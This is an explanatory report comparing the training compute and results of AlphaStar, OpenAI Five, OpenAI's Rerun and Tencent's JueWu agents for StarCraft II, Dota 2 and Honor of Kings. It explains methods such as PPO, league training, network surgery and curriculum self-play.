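# Cheaper reproductions of professional-level StarCraft II and MOBA play after AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

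## What did AlphaStar and OpenAI Five achieve, and with how much computing?

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are AI systems that learned to play video games well enough to beat professional players. DeepMind, Google's AI company, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a two-player strategy game. OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a game between two teams of five.

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five reached professional level after training on thousands of processors for weeks or months, which few other organisations could afford. Over the next three years or so, several teams tried to reach the same level with less computing. Judging their success requires knowing how well the original systems played and how much computing their training used.

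### The games

StarCraft II is a war game in which each player picks one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and call for different strategies. Players start with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources for more workers, buildings, research or soldiers. Whoever loses every building loses the game. Adding workers brings in more resources minutes later but leaves the base weakly defended until then, so a lot depends on guessing what the opponent is doing. Players see only the areas near their own units and must send scouts to learn about the rest. Both players act at the same time. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues published the full account of AlphaStar, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in October 2019. They estimate that a game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with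 roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step.

Dota 2 is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA). Two teams of five start in opposite corners of a square map, and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Small computer-controlled soldiers stream towards the enemy base throughout the game. Players earn gold by killing the other team's soldiers and spend it on equipment that helps their heroes win fights. Winning fights lets a team reach the enemy's "ancient", and destroying this structure wins the game. As in StarCraft, fog hides the enemy. Unlike a StarCraft player, who commands a whole army alone, a MOBA team must coordinate five heroes.

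A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, which comes to about 20,000 steps per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021). Teams choose from 117 heroes before a match, so an easy way to make the game smaller is to limit the hero pool, the set of heroes a system has trained to use and face.

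### How the systems learned

Each system is a neural network, called the policy, that takes in what the player can currently see and assigns a probability to every possible action. One observation plus the action chosen in reply is an agent step, and the policy is trained on these steps. OpenAI Five's network had 159 million parameters and AlphaStar's had 139 million, of which only 55 million were needed to play.

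AlphaStar began with imitation learning. DeepMind trained the network to predict each human action in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth of the rankings, then did the same with 16,000 games won by very strong players. Imitation learning alone produced an agent rated above 84% of ranked players. OpenAI Five used no human games and started from random parameters.

Both projects then used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error on a reward. A second output of the network, the value function, predicts the reward still to come. Actions become more likely if they lead to better results than predicted, and less likely if they lead to worse ones. DeepMind's basic reward was the result of the game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. OpenAI added rewards for things like gold and kills. In a test on a one-against-one version of Dota, OpenAI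 (2018) found that rewarding only wins and losses made training about ten times slower.

OpenAI's learning method was Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO. Let r be the probability of an action under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that played the game, and let A be the advantage, the amount by which the outcome beat the forecast. A naive learner would simply push up r × A. PPO pushes up the smaller of

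r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A,

where the clip function holds r between its two limits. OpenAI set ε to 0.2. Once an update has made a good action 20% likelier, going further earns nothing, so a few lucky games cannot drag the policy far from what already worked. AlphaStar used a different method of the same general family, with corrections that let it learn from games that a slightly older version of the policy had played.

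Both teams divided the work between actors, which play the game, and learners, which update the network. In OpenAI's system, ordinary processors (CPUs) ran thousands of copies of the game, one pool of graphics processors (GPUs) ran the policy that chose the moves, and a separate pool of "optimizer" GPUs did the learning and sent out new parameters about once a minute. Such systems need many actors because experience becomes less useful for training as it ages. In small-scale tests, Berner and colleagues found that using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that data from about eight parameter versions back, a delay of a few minutes, also slowed it badly.

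In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest policy and 20% against older ones. A known weakness of self-play is that the agent can cycle through strategies, forgetting at each switch how to beat what it beat before, and StarCraft II has many such cycles. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the *Nature* result, illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors, in which an agent that favours rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

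DeepMind trained AlphaStar with league training, which is self-play among a growing population of agents with different roles. Main agents trained to beat every other agent, main exploiters played only against main agents to find their weaknesses, and league exploiters looked for strategies that beat the whole population. DeepMind periodically added frozen copies of agents to the population as new opponents, and often reset exploiters to the imitation-trained starting point so that they would try something new. A main agent played 35% of its games in plain self-play and 50% against frozen copies. Each copy was weighted by (1 − x)^p, where x is the main agent's chance of beating it and a larger p favours the hardest opponents more strongly. The remaining 15% of games were against main agents that it could no longer beat and old exploiters.

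Vinyals and colleagues measured what exploiters contribute in a reduced test, with one map and only Protoss against Protoss. Main agents training alone reached 1,540 on the Elo scale, a rating in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. With both kinds of exploiter in the league, the main agents reached 1,824. The full league had three main agents, one per race, and nine exploiters, so the exploiters, which never played a human, used three quarters of the training hardware.

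AlphaStar used human games throughout training. A policy that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft clumsily and lose if it tries them, so it will stop trying, even though good players win with aircraft. To counter this, DeepMind used a statistic z, which summarizes one human game by its first 20 buildings and units and a record of everything the player built or researched. In some training games the agent received a z and earned extra reward for following it. Throughout training, it was also penalized for drifting away from the imitation-trained policy. Removing all human data in the same reduced setting left an agent at 149 Elo, below the easiest opponent that ships with the game (418). AlphaStar's methods therefore depended on human games at that scale, which matters when comparing its computing with that of a system that learned from nothing.

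### What they achieved

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won a best-of-three match against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) later estimated that training this version took 35 PFLOPS-days of computing, a unit explained below. Later that month, OpenAI Five lost to professionals at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. On 13 April 2019, playing version 7.21d of the game, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI (2019) said the major change between the losses and the win was eight times more training compute, and that scale was the fundamental improvement the problem had needed. This surprised the team, which had expected to need cleverer algorithms.

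OpenAI Five beat OG at a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, not the network, decided what each hero bought. OpenAI had tried training with up to 25 heroes, but play with the newer heroes had only reached about the 95th percentile of players and was improving too slowly to be ready for the match. In the week after the match, OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost to 29 teams, although 3,140 of its wins came from humans abandoning the game.

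There were two versions of AlphaStar, and their results are easy to confuse. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement, covered matches from December 2018 in which the system beat the professionals Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, while TLO usually played Zerg. This version played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, and saw all visible units at once without having to move a camera. A prototype that had to move the camera, trained for seven days, then lost an exhibition game to MaNa.

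The AlphaStar version in *Nature* played all three races, against all three. It used a camera and was limited to 22 actions per five seconds. DeepMind entered it anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service. On balance patch 4.9.3, it reached a match-making rating (MMR) of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. All three ratings are at the level of Grandmaster, the top league, and higher than those of 99.8% of the about 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

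Those ratings come from short runs of online games, 30 per race for the final version, not from matches against a prepared professional. Vinyals and colleagues put TLO's rating at 6,334, so on four maps the *Nature* AlphaStar was close to a working professional with its best race and some way behind with its worst. That is a weaker claim than beating the world champions, but it concerns a fuller version of the game.

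Progress also slowed as training went on. AlphaStar reached the top 0.5% of players after 27 days of league training and the top 0.15% after another 17. It was probably slightly stronger at 27 days than that ranking suggests, because DeepMind ended the test early, while the rating was still rising, when the agent was no longer anonymous. Even so, more than a third of the training time went into getting from that level to Grandmaster with every race. A system that stops slightly short of AlphaStar's final level can therefore use much less computing.

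### What the training runs used

| | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar (*Nature* version) |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 180 days, spread over ten months | 44 days |
| Learning | 480–1,536 GPUs | 1,536 TPU cores |
| Running the policy | 500–1,440 GPUs | 1,536 TPU cores |
| Running the game | 80,000–172,800 CPUs | about 50,000 CPU cores |

Each of AlphaStar's 12 agents used 256 cores of Google's third-generation AI chip, the TPU, with half for playing and half for learning. That made 3,072 cores in all. Each agent ran 16,000 games at once, and its learner processed about 50,000 agent steps per second.

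Comparing the two columns requires a common unit. Device-days, such as GPU-days or TPU core-days, are easy to add up. AlphaStar used 3,072 × 44, or about 135,000 TPU core-days. But a GPU and a TPU core differ in speed, so it is better to count operations. A PFLOPS-day is a day of calculation at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Berner and colleagues multiplied the operations in each learning step by the number of steps and GPUs, and got 770±50 PFLOPS-days for OpenAI Five on the day of the OG match. That is 6.7 × 10^22 operations, which is also the figure the research group Epoch AI lists for OpenAI Five in its table of training runs.

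The 770 figure counts only the optimizer GPUs. It excludes the GPUs that ran the policy and the CPUs that ran the game. In Berner and colleagues' breakdown, optimization was about 30% of the dollar cost, the policy GPUs another 30%, the game CPUs 30% and overheads the last 10%. Repeating the run would therefore have cost more than three times as much as the optimization alone.

The gap is probably smaller when measured in operations. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis whose method Berner and colleagues followed, counts a full training pass as three times as many operations as running the network. If OpenAI Five used each sample about once, running the policy would have added about 260 PFLOPS-days, for a total a little above 1,000. The policy GPUs would then have done perhaps a third as much arithmetic as the optimizers, though they cost the same.

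DeepMind published no such count for AlphaStar, but the hardware gives a rough one. Google Cloud's *TPU v3* specification lists two cores per chip and a peak of 123 × 10^12 operations per second for each chip. The calculation then runs:

- 3,072 cores are 1,536 chips, with a combined peak of about 189 PFLOPS;
- over 44 days that makes about 8,300 PFLOPS-days if every chip had run flat out;
- at 33% of peak, the share that OpenAI usually assumed for GPUs, it makes about 2,700 PFLOPS-days.

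The learners account for about half of that, some 1,400, which is the figure to compare with OpenAI Five's 770. OpenAI warned that such estimates can easily be off by a factor of two, so AlphaStar's learners may have used anywhere from about as much computing as OpenAI's optimizers to nearly four times as much.

OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over its ten months of training. AlphaStar's learners trained on each step twice, so each agent collected about 25,000 new steps per second, or some 95 billion over the run. Each step covered 370 milliseconds of play on average, which comes to roughly 1,100 years per agent and 13,000 for the league. OpenAI Five's run was therefore more than three times larger in years of play, although AlphaStar's probably used more operations. Years of play are also a poor unit because OpenAI Five acted every 133 milliseconds, so a year of its play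 held almost three times as many steps as a year of AlphaStar's. A later system reported to have trained on fewer years of play, or fewer steps, may not have used proportionally less computing, or any less at all.

The Register (2019) estimated that AlphaStar's TPUs would have cost $3.2 million at Google's public rental rate. The estimate excludes the CPUs, and DeepMind, as part of Google, presumably did not pay that rate.

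None of these figures includes experiments done before or during the final run. For OpenAI Five, it is especially hard to say which training belongs to the final run. The game or the network changed every couple of weeks, and OpenAI carried the trained network over to the new version instead of starting again. Berner and colleagues advised taking the 770 figure with "a large grain of salt" because the amount of earlier training it includes depends on when the team last chose to restart. OpenAI's second run, which used 150 PFLOPS-days, doesn't have this problem because it started from scratch on the finished system.

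## Why did OpenAI's second training run cost a fifth of the first?

Five weeks after OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI began training a second Dota 2 agent, called Rerun, from random parameters. Rerun used 150±5 PFLOPS-days for learning, against 770±50 for OpenAI Five, and became the stronger player. Both runs used PPO and self-play, and Rerun used OpenAI Five's final network architecture. Rerun needed less compute mostly because it started after the developers had worked out what to train, which they were still doing during OpenAI Five's ten months of training.

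### Surgery

During those ten months the system changed every week or two. Valve released new versions of Dota 2, while OpenAI added parts of the game it had initially left out and kept adjusting the network and its inputs. Such changes can alter the size of the network's layers or the meaning of its inputs, so that the old parameters no longer fit. The safe response is to retrain from scratch, which OpenAI wrote in August 2018 was its usual practice, but that would have cost too much for a run that took months.

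OpenAI's alternative was "surgery", which builds the new network out of the old one's parameters. In the simplest case, Berner and colleagues required that

new policy(o) = old policy(o) for every observation o,

so that the new network starts out playing exactly as the old one did.

Suppose one layer computes y = W₁x + B₁, the next computes z = W₂y + B₂, and the team wants to make y longer. It fills the new rows of W₁ and B₁ with random numbers and the new columns of W₂ with zeros. The next layer multiplies every new entry of y by zero, so z and everything after it stay the same. Training can later change the zeros if the new entries are useful. The new rows are random because units that start out identical tend to receive identical updates and never learn to do different jobs.

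New inputs, such as timers for when certain creatures appear, get zero weights in the same way. Because the old and new networks read different inputs, the rule applies to the underlying state of the game. In any given state, both networks must give each action the same probability.

Some changes could satisfy the rule only roughly. In August 2018 OpenAI doubled the network's LSTM, the layer that carries memory from one step to the next, from 2,048 units to 4,096. This increased the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million. Because an LSTM feeds its state back into itself, random new weights would have disturbed the agent's play, while setting them to zero would have left the new units permanently identical. The team used small random weights, choosing the largest that caused no noticeable loss of skill.

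New rules and actions needed another method. Buyback, for example, lets a player pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately. When OpenAI switched this decision from a script to the network all at once, the network used Buyback badly, and the agent began adapting its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused it. So the team introduced such changes in a few training games at first and slowly raised the share to 100%. If skill fell, they went back and tried again more slowly.

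Surgery rarely let the team remove anything, so obsolete inputs stayed in the network with their values fixed. Some operations failed and OpenAI had to undo them. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) calls the approach ad hoc and points out that it cannot convert a network to an arbitrary new design, such as from one without memory to one with it. OpenAI avoided that restriction in a later project with a robot hand by training a new network to imitate the old one's choices.

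Deciding by hand which parameters to keep was also slow. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019) automated it in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* by tracing which inputs reach which parameters in the old and new networks. When they added 12 inputs per hero to the network that had played OG, their program took about 38 seconds to work out how to carry over 98.68% of the parameters.

Berner and colleagues count more than twenty successful surgeries. One moved OpenAI Five to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against OG, too late to retrain from scratch. They estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten. If each restart had used as much compute as Rerun, the total would have been 3,000 PFLOPS-days, compared with the 820 that OpenAI Five had used when OpenAI switched it off. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison overstates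 the savings from surgery, since a team that had to restart every time would have made fewer changes.

### Rerun

OpenAI trained Rerun to check how much surgery had saved. It ran on 512 GPUs for learning, 512 for running the policy and 51,200 CPUs for playing the game, about the smallest scale OpenAI Five had used.

Berner and colleagues say that Rerun trained from 18 May to 12 June 2019, which is 25 days, but also that it took two months. "June" is almost certainly a slip for "July", because their appendix dates the computing from 18 May to 12 July and their schedule of settings includes a change on day 42. Over 55 days, the learning GPUs would have used about 28,000 GPU-days, and the GPUs running the policy would have used about the same amount.

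Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It was still improving and further changes to its training schedule were planned, but OpenAI stopped there because the aim was only to show that the finished code could reproduce the earlier result. Berner and colleagues list no matches between Rerun and professionals, so the evidence that it played at a professional level is its record against the agent that had beaten OG on version 7.21d with 17 heroes. The wide margin makes this fairly good evidence, though agents that learn by self-play can share weaknesses that only an outside opponent would find.

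Even with the finished training setup, agents trained from scratch began to lose skill when the item Divine Rapier was available from the start. Divine Rapier is powerful, but it drops to the ground when its owner dies, and either team can then pick it up. When OpenAI repeated the experiment without it, the agents kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards too erratic to predict. OpenAI Five may have avoided this problem because it encountered Divine Rapier only after its heroes had begun sharing all their rewards equally.

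### What the factor of five measures

The first run used about 5.1 times as much compute as the second (770 versus 150), or between 4.6 and 5.7 times given the stated uncertainties. The 770 includes training on versions of Dota 2 that Valve had since replaced. It also includes tests of different settings, which the team ran inside the main run because separate tests of that size would have taken too much compute. Some of those tests went badly. In the last days before The International in August 2018, the team kept changing the learning rate by hand in the hope of a sudden improvement, and then lost both games.

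Rerun skipped all of this. OpenAI changed only four settings during the run, following a schedule it had drawn up from its experience with OpenAI Five:

- the learning rate, which sets the size of each update;
- a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring;
- how far ahead the agent counts rewards;
- how much of each hero's reward its teammates share.

The 150 PFLOPS-days are therefore the compute needed to train the agent once someone knows how. Berner and colleagues write that training like Rerun from the beginning would have been ideal but was impossible without the lessons of the first run. OpenAI used 820 + 150 = 970 PFLOPS-days to get Rerun, not counting any smaller experiments.

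Whoever comes second can make this kind of saving. Epoch AI describes a similar pattern in more recent work, estimating that the final training runs of released models took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. A competitor who learned what worked could therefore reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost.

A new algorithm can reduce the computing needed for even the first successful run, and it can carry over to other problems. According to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, cut the operations needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition by a factor of 14. People have since used it in many other networks. Rerun had no comparable new technique, and much of what OpenAI had learned was specific to Dota 2. Hernandez and Brown include Rerun in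 their list of efficiency gains, but warn that a "hard to pin portion" of the extra computing OpenAI Five used came from the changing game.

Hindsight may not explain the whole difference in compute. OpenAI Five levelled off below the skill that Rerun reached, even though it used about five times as much compute and finished training on the same version of the game. Long training may have made its network worse at learning. *AltNet* reviews several studies that found such a decline, which researchers call plasticity loss, and says that its precise cause is unknown. Berner and colleagues did not test for it, so this remains a guess. If it is right, some of OpenAI Five's later training improved it very little, and a restart would have helped even without better settings.

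### Batch size and the quality of the data

Rerun also used a smaller batch size, the number of game steps that the learners average over in each update. Its batch was 983,040 steps, and OpenAI Five's was usually two to three times as large. Whether this made Rerun cheaper depends on how much a larger batch speeds up learning.

Berner and colleagues tested this in runs of about a week at an eighth of Rerun's scale. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which random play scores 0, a simple scripted bot about 105 and the version that beat OG 254. Each time they doubled the batch, they also doubled the GPUs and CPUs, so the learners had twice as much fresh data. If learning was then twice as fast, the total computing would stay the same.

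Using a larger batch did not reduce the computing needed for Rerun, OpenAI's second training run. Rerun's batch was eight times larger than the 122,880-step batch it was compared with, and it brought the agent to a rating of 175 about 2.5 times sooner. Using eight times the hardware for 1/2.5 of the time takes 8 ÷ 2.5 = 3.2 times the computing. OpenAI used the larger batch to finish sooner, since it would have expected Rerun to take five months instead of two with the smaller one.

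They add that the speedup seemed to grow with skill, so the penalty may be smaller later in training. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, give a reason to expect this. Each update is an estimate from a sample of games, and a larger batch makes it less noisy. If N is the batch size at which the noise is about as large as the signal, the progress per update is proportional to

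1 / (1 + N/B),

where B is the batch size. While B is far below N, doubling it nearly doubles progress. Far above N, extra data is mostly wasted.

For five-against-five Dota 2, McCandlish and colleagues measured N at about 100,000 at the start of training and 24 million on average over a run. With those values, the formula gives a speedup from the eightfold increase of about 1.6 at the start and about 7.7 at the average, where the increase would require almost no extra computing. These results are rough, since McCandlish and colleagues claim only to predict useful batch sizes to within an order of magnitude, but the results agree with what Berner and colleagues saw.

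Batch size explains only a small part of the fivefold difference. If larger batches had sped up learning as little throughout training as they did early on, a batch two to three times larger would have used about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much computing. Larger batches were expected to help more later in training, which would make the difference smaller. Berner and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may have made the larger ones less effective.

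The same series of small runs showed how much the learners depended on fresh data. The team held data back in a queue to measure how much a lag of eight parameter versions slowed training. Early in the project, the machines playing the game sent in data only when a game ended. By then the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and learning from it was often useless or harmful. In the final system, the machines sent data every 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play.

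This sensitivity may not be universal. In work on language models, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that allowing older data into training slowed early learning, while *DORA* (2026) found almost no loss of quality with a lag of at most three versions. However, *DORA* compared how often fresh and stale answers were correct, not how fast a model learns from them.

Using each piece of data more than once saves on playing games and running the policy, which made up about 60% of OpenAI Five's cost, but it also slowed learning. Berner and colleagues tested this by cutting the number of machines that played while leaving the learners unchanged. Using data two or three times halved the speed of learning, and at about six uses the agent never reached a rating of 75, which is well below the scripted bot's. Fewer machines also meant fewer different games, so repetition may not be the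 only cause.

Based on OpenAI's own cost shares, using every sample twice would raise the total cost of training by 40%. It would halve the 60% spent on generating games, which would cut the daily cost to 70% of the original, but training would take twice as long. The learning method needed a constant supply of new games, and neither OpenAI Five nor Rerun removed that need.

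## How did Tencent's JueWu reach professional level in Honor of Kings?

Rerun, like OpenAI Five, could play only 17 heroes. Tencent, the Chinese company that publishes the mobile game Honor of Kings, reached 40 in 2020 with an agent called JueWu. After two weeks of training on 320 GPUs, JueWu won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams. Tencent achieved this mainly by changing the order in which it introduced heroes during training.

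Honor of Kings is a five-against-five MOBA like Dota 2, but simpler. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), it has a smaller map, fewer skills per hero, fewer items that players must activate, and shorter games. An agent for Honor of Kings should therefore need less computation than one for Dota 2, even if both learn in the same way.

Tencent also owned the game, so it could run the game engine on its own cluster, invite professionals from the league it had founded, and put an agent into the live game for the public to play against.

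### Several agents with one name

JueWu is the Chinese name of a Tencent AI Lab project that began in 2017. The company usually calls it Wukong AI in English. According to 12Fly's *Tencent Wukong AI defeated professional players!* (2019), the name implies deep understanding.

Several agents have been called JueWu. Synced (2018), a technology news site, used the name for a system that learned strategy from human games. Yuan (2019) used it for an agent that played one against one. Tencent's own researchers later used it for the five-against-five agent that Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Two later Tencent papers, *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2024), use the name WuKong for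 the same agent. The five-against-five agent is the one that won 40 of 42 matches.

### Learning from human games

Tencent designed its 2018 system to copy how strong players recognise the phase of the game, such as the opening or the late game, and decide where on the map to go. One layer of the model recognised the phase and another predicted the best region for each hero. The output of these layers guided the choice of individual moves. Synced's *Tencent AI Trounces Pro Team in China’s #1 Mobile Game* (2019) reports that the system beat a team of players from the top 1%.

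Tencent later put strategy and moment-to-moment control into a single network, JueWu-SL, which learned only by imitation. *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020) describes it as competitive with players at High King, the game's highest rank. JueWu-SL won eight of ten matches against top amateurs. Training took about 36 hours per hero on 16 Nvidia P40 GPUs, or about 24 GPU-days.

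Imitation took this little compute because Tencent could train on existing games instead of using thousands of CPUs to generate new ones, and the agent did not have to discover good play for itself. But JueWu-SL's opponents were amateurs, and Tencent's agents that beat professionals all used reinforcement learning.

### One hero against one hero

Ye, Liu and colleagues developed many of the later agent's methods on a smaller problem, the one-against-one mode of Honor of Kings, in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In this mode, both players pick the same hero and fight until one base falls. People mostly use it to practise, so there were too few good recorded games to imitate. Tencent instead trained a separate agent for each hero through self-play. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), each agent's opponents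 were picked at random from its past versions, with no league of exploiters.

Each hero used 48 P40 GPUs and 18,000 CPU cores, which generated about 500 years of play per day. For the hero Di Renjie, training went as follows:

- after about 6 hours, the agent beat the game's built-in AI every time;
- after about 30 hours, it played like the top 1% of humans;
- after about 70 hours, it was comparable to professionals;
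- after about 80 hours, it stopped improving much.

Eighty hours on 48 GPUs is 160 GPU-days, nearly seven times what JueWu-SL needed per hero on the same type of GPU. At 500 years a day, the agent trained on about 1,700 years of play with one hero.

An action in Honor of Kings has several parts: which button to press, which direction to move or aim, and which unit to attack. The right direction depends on the button, and a network that models all these dependencies is hard to design. Tencent had the network predict each part separately, then used an "action mask" to rule out choices that made no sense, such as walking into an obstacle or using a skill that had not recharged.

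Ye and colleagues tested the mask and two other components by adding each to a basic version of the agent, whose performance leveled off after 80 hours.

| Version | Win rate against the basic version | Time to level off |
|---|---|---|
| With action mask | 50.5% | 65 hours |
| With target attention | 75% | 90 hours |
| With memory layer (LSTM) | 73% | 100 hours |
| With all three | 90% | 80 hours |

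The mask made training faster but didn't make the agent any better. Target attention compares the current situation with each possible target, and the memory layer helps with sequences of skills. These two made the agent stronger but slower to train. With all three, Tencent trained a much stronger agent in the original 80 hours.

Five leading professionals each played the agent in a best-of-five series, using a hero they specialised in. The agent won four series 3–0 and one 3–1. At the ChinaJoy trade fair in Shanghai in August 2019, members of the public who ranked in the top 1% could win a $600 phone by beating the agent. They won 4 of 2,100 games.

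These results are strong evidence of skill at controlling a single hero but weaker evidence about professional play, since professionals compete five against five and this mode has no teammates to coordinate with.

### The match in Kuala Lumpur

On 2 August 2019, a five-against-five version of JueWu beat professionals at the Honor of Kings World Champion Cup in Kuala Lumpur. Synced reports that the game lasted 16 minutes, while The Star's *Tencent's AI beats human players to win Honour Of Kings mobile game* (2019) reports 30 minutes.

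The human team had five professionals, four Chinese and one Malaysian, all from different clubs. They did not normally play together, and teamwork matters a great deal in a MOBA. The system's win in this single exhibition game shows that it could beat professionals, but is little evidence of how often it would.

In that game, the humans played Cao Cao, Nakoruru, Wu Zetian, Di Renjie and Zhang Fei. The AI played Dharma, Athena, Wang Zhaojun, Consort Yu and the bull demon Niumo, apparently listed as Toro in Tencent's 2020 paper. The same ten heroes, divided differently, made up the first training line-up for the 2020 agent, so the 2019 version may have known few others. Ye and colleagues say that an agent with a ten-hero pool reaches professional level quickly, so they had to work out how to add the rest.

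### Why more heroes are hard

A line-up is a choice of ten heroes and a division of them into two teams. With N heroes in the pool, the number of line-ups is

C(N, 10) × C(10, 5),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The second factor is always 252. With OpenAI Five's 17 heroes there are 4,900,896 line-ups. With 40 heroes there are 213,610,453,056, about 44,000 times as many. The 2025 review puts the figure for a pool of 113 heroes at 1.56 × 10^16.

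12Fly reports that the 2019 system played more than 400 years of self-play games a day, or about 13 million games if each lasts 16 minutes. At this rate, it could play every line-up from a pool of 17 heroes once in about nine hours, but a pool of 40 would take about 45 years. With 40 heroes, the agent therefore has to learn from a tiny sample of line-ups and play well in ones it has not seen in training.

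Each hero also gets less practice as the pool grows. A given hero appears in 59% of randomly drawn games with a pool of 17, but in only 25% with a pool of 40. Heroes have different skills, so what the agent learns about one is of limited use for another. Early in training all ten heroes play badly, so it is hard to tell whether a fight went wrong because of a hero's own choices or its teammates' choices.

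### The curriculum

Tencent's solution was curriculum self-play learning, which starts with a few fixed line-ups and only later mixes the heroes. It has three phases.

**Fixed line-ups.** Tencent divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and split each group into two teams. It used data from human games to make the teams about equally strong, since an agent learns little from games that one side nearly always wins. A "teacher" network with 9 million parameters then trained by self-play on each line-up. Each teacher had to learn only one line-up instead of 213 billion, so it learned quickly, and its skill levelled off after about 72 hours. Tencent trained two teachers at a time, each on half of the hardware, so all four took 144 hours.

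Tencent then used distillation to train one larger "student" network, with 17 million parameters, to copy all four teachers. The student played the games itself, and training moved its action probabilities and reward forecasts towards those of the teacher for the line-up being played. This meant it was trained on the situations that its own mistakes led to, which it might never have seen by watching the teachers. Distillation took 48 hours, and the student ended up only slightly weaker than its teachers.

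**Random line-ups.** The student could now play 40 heroes, but only in the four line-ups it had learned. In the last phase, it went back to self-play with line-ups drawn at random from the whole pool. Since it could already play each hero, it mainly had to learn how to combine them. This phase took another 144 hours.

The third phase draws heroes at random from the pool, as OpenAI had done from the start of training. Because of the earlier phases of the curriculum, the agent's teammates and opponents are already competent when it meets an unfamiliar combination of heroes, so the results of its games are more informative.

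### Training on old games

Tencent's agents learned with a modified version of PPO, the method OpenAI had used. Ye, Liu and colleagues introduced the modification for the one-against-one agent. PPO clips r, the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. This limits what the learner can gain by making a good action more likely, but not the loss from an action that turned out badly and has since become much more likely.

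Such cases come up when thousands of machines send in games, because many of those games come from older versions of the policy. Tencent's version, dual-clip PPO, adds a second limit. When the advantage A is negative, it maximises

max( min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ), c × A ),

where c is a constant greater than 1. Tencent set ε to 0.2 and c to 3.

Suppose an old version of the policy rarely chose a certain action, and the current version is ten times as likely to choose it, so r is 10. The action went worse than forecast, with an advantage A of −1. Then r × A is −10, and the clipped term is 1.2 × −1 = −1.2. Standard PPO uses the smaller of the two, −10. Dual-clip PPO uses the larger of −10 and c × A, which gives −3 with c = 3.

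The value −3 stays constant under small changes to the policy, so the sample has no effect on the update. Under standard PPO, its gradient would have been ten times as large as that of a similar sample from a fresh game. Dual-clip PPO discards some evidence that the action went badly. But if the current policy chooses that action ten times as often, new games will soon contain it, and those samples will have a ratio close to 1.

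OpenAI dealt with old data by delivering new data faster, whereas dual-clip PPO makes the learner more tolerant of old data. When Ye and colleagues compared the 40-hero agent with and without dual-clip PPO, using the same time and hardware for both, the version with it reached a higher Elo rating.

### Five forecasts instead of one

The advantage estimate depends on how well the value function predicts future reward. In a MOBA, the reward combines many signals, some arriving every second and others once a game, so a single prediction of the total is noisy. JueWu's network predicted the future reward for each of five reward groups separately, then took a weighted sum of the predictions.

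| Value head | Rewards it forecasts |
|---|---|
| Farming | Gold, experience, mana and attacks on neutral monsters, with a tiny penalty for idleness |
| Kills and deaths | Kills, assists, bonuses from major monsters, finding hidden enemies, and a penalty for dying |
| Damage | The hero's own health and damage to enemy heroes |
| Pushing | Attacks on enemy turrets and on the enemy base |
| Winning | Destroying the enemy base |

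Killing an enemy added 1 point, dying subtracted 1, and destroying the base added 2.5. Forecasting different rewards separately let the network learn to predict, for example, that a hero was about to collect a lot of gold even when it couldn't predict the winner.

The value function also received information that the player could not see, including the positions of enemies hidden by fog. Tencent could allow this because only training uses the value function. The policy, which chooses the moves during a match, received only what a human player would see. Both the separate forecasts and the hidden information raised the agent's Elo rating above what it reached with OpenAI Five's method of estimating value.

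### Choosing the heroes

Before a match, the teams take turns picking heroes, and a good pick depends on what the other side will choose next. With 17 heroes, OpenAI could estimate the odds of winning for every possible line-up in advance. That was no longer practical with 40 heroes, so Tencent used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations of the draft and focuses on the promising ones.

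To let the search judge a line-up without playing the match, Tencent trained a network to predict the winner from the line-up, using 30 million samples from the finished agent's games against itself. It then trained a second network to judge unfinished drafts, so the search did not have to follow each one to the end. This network was trained on 10 million line-ups, with one sample for each of the ten picks.

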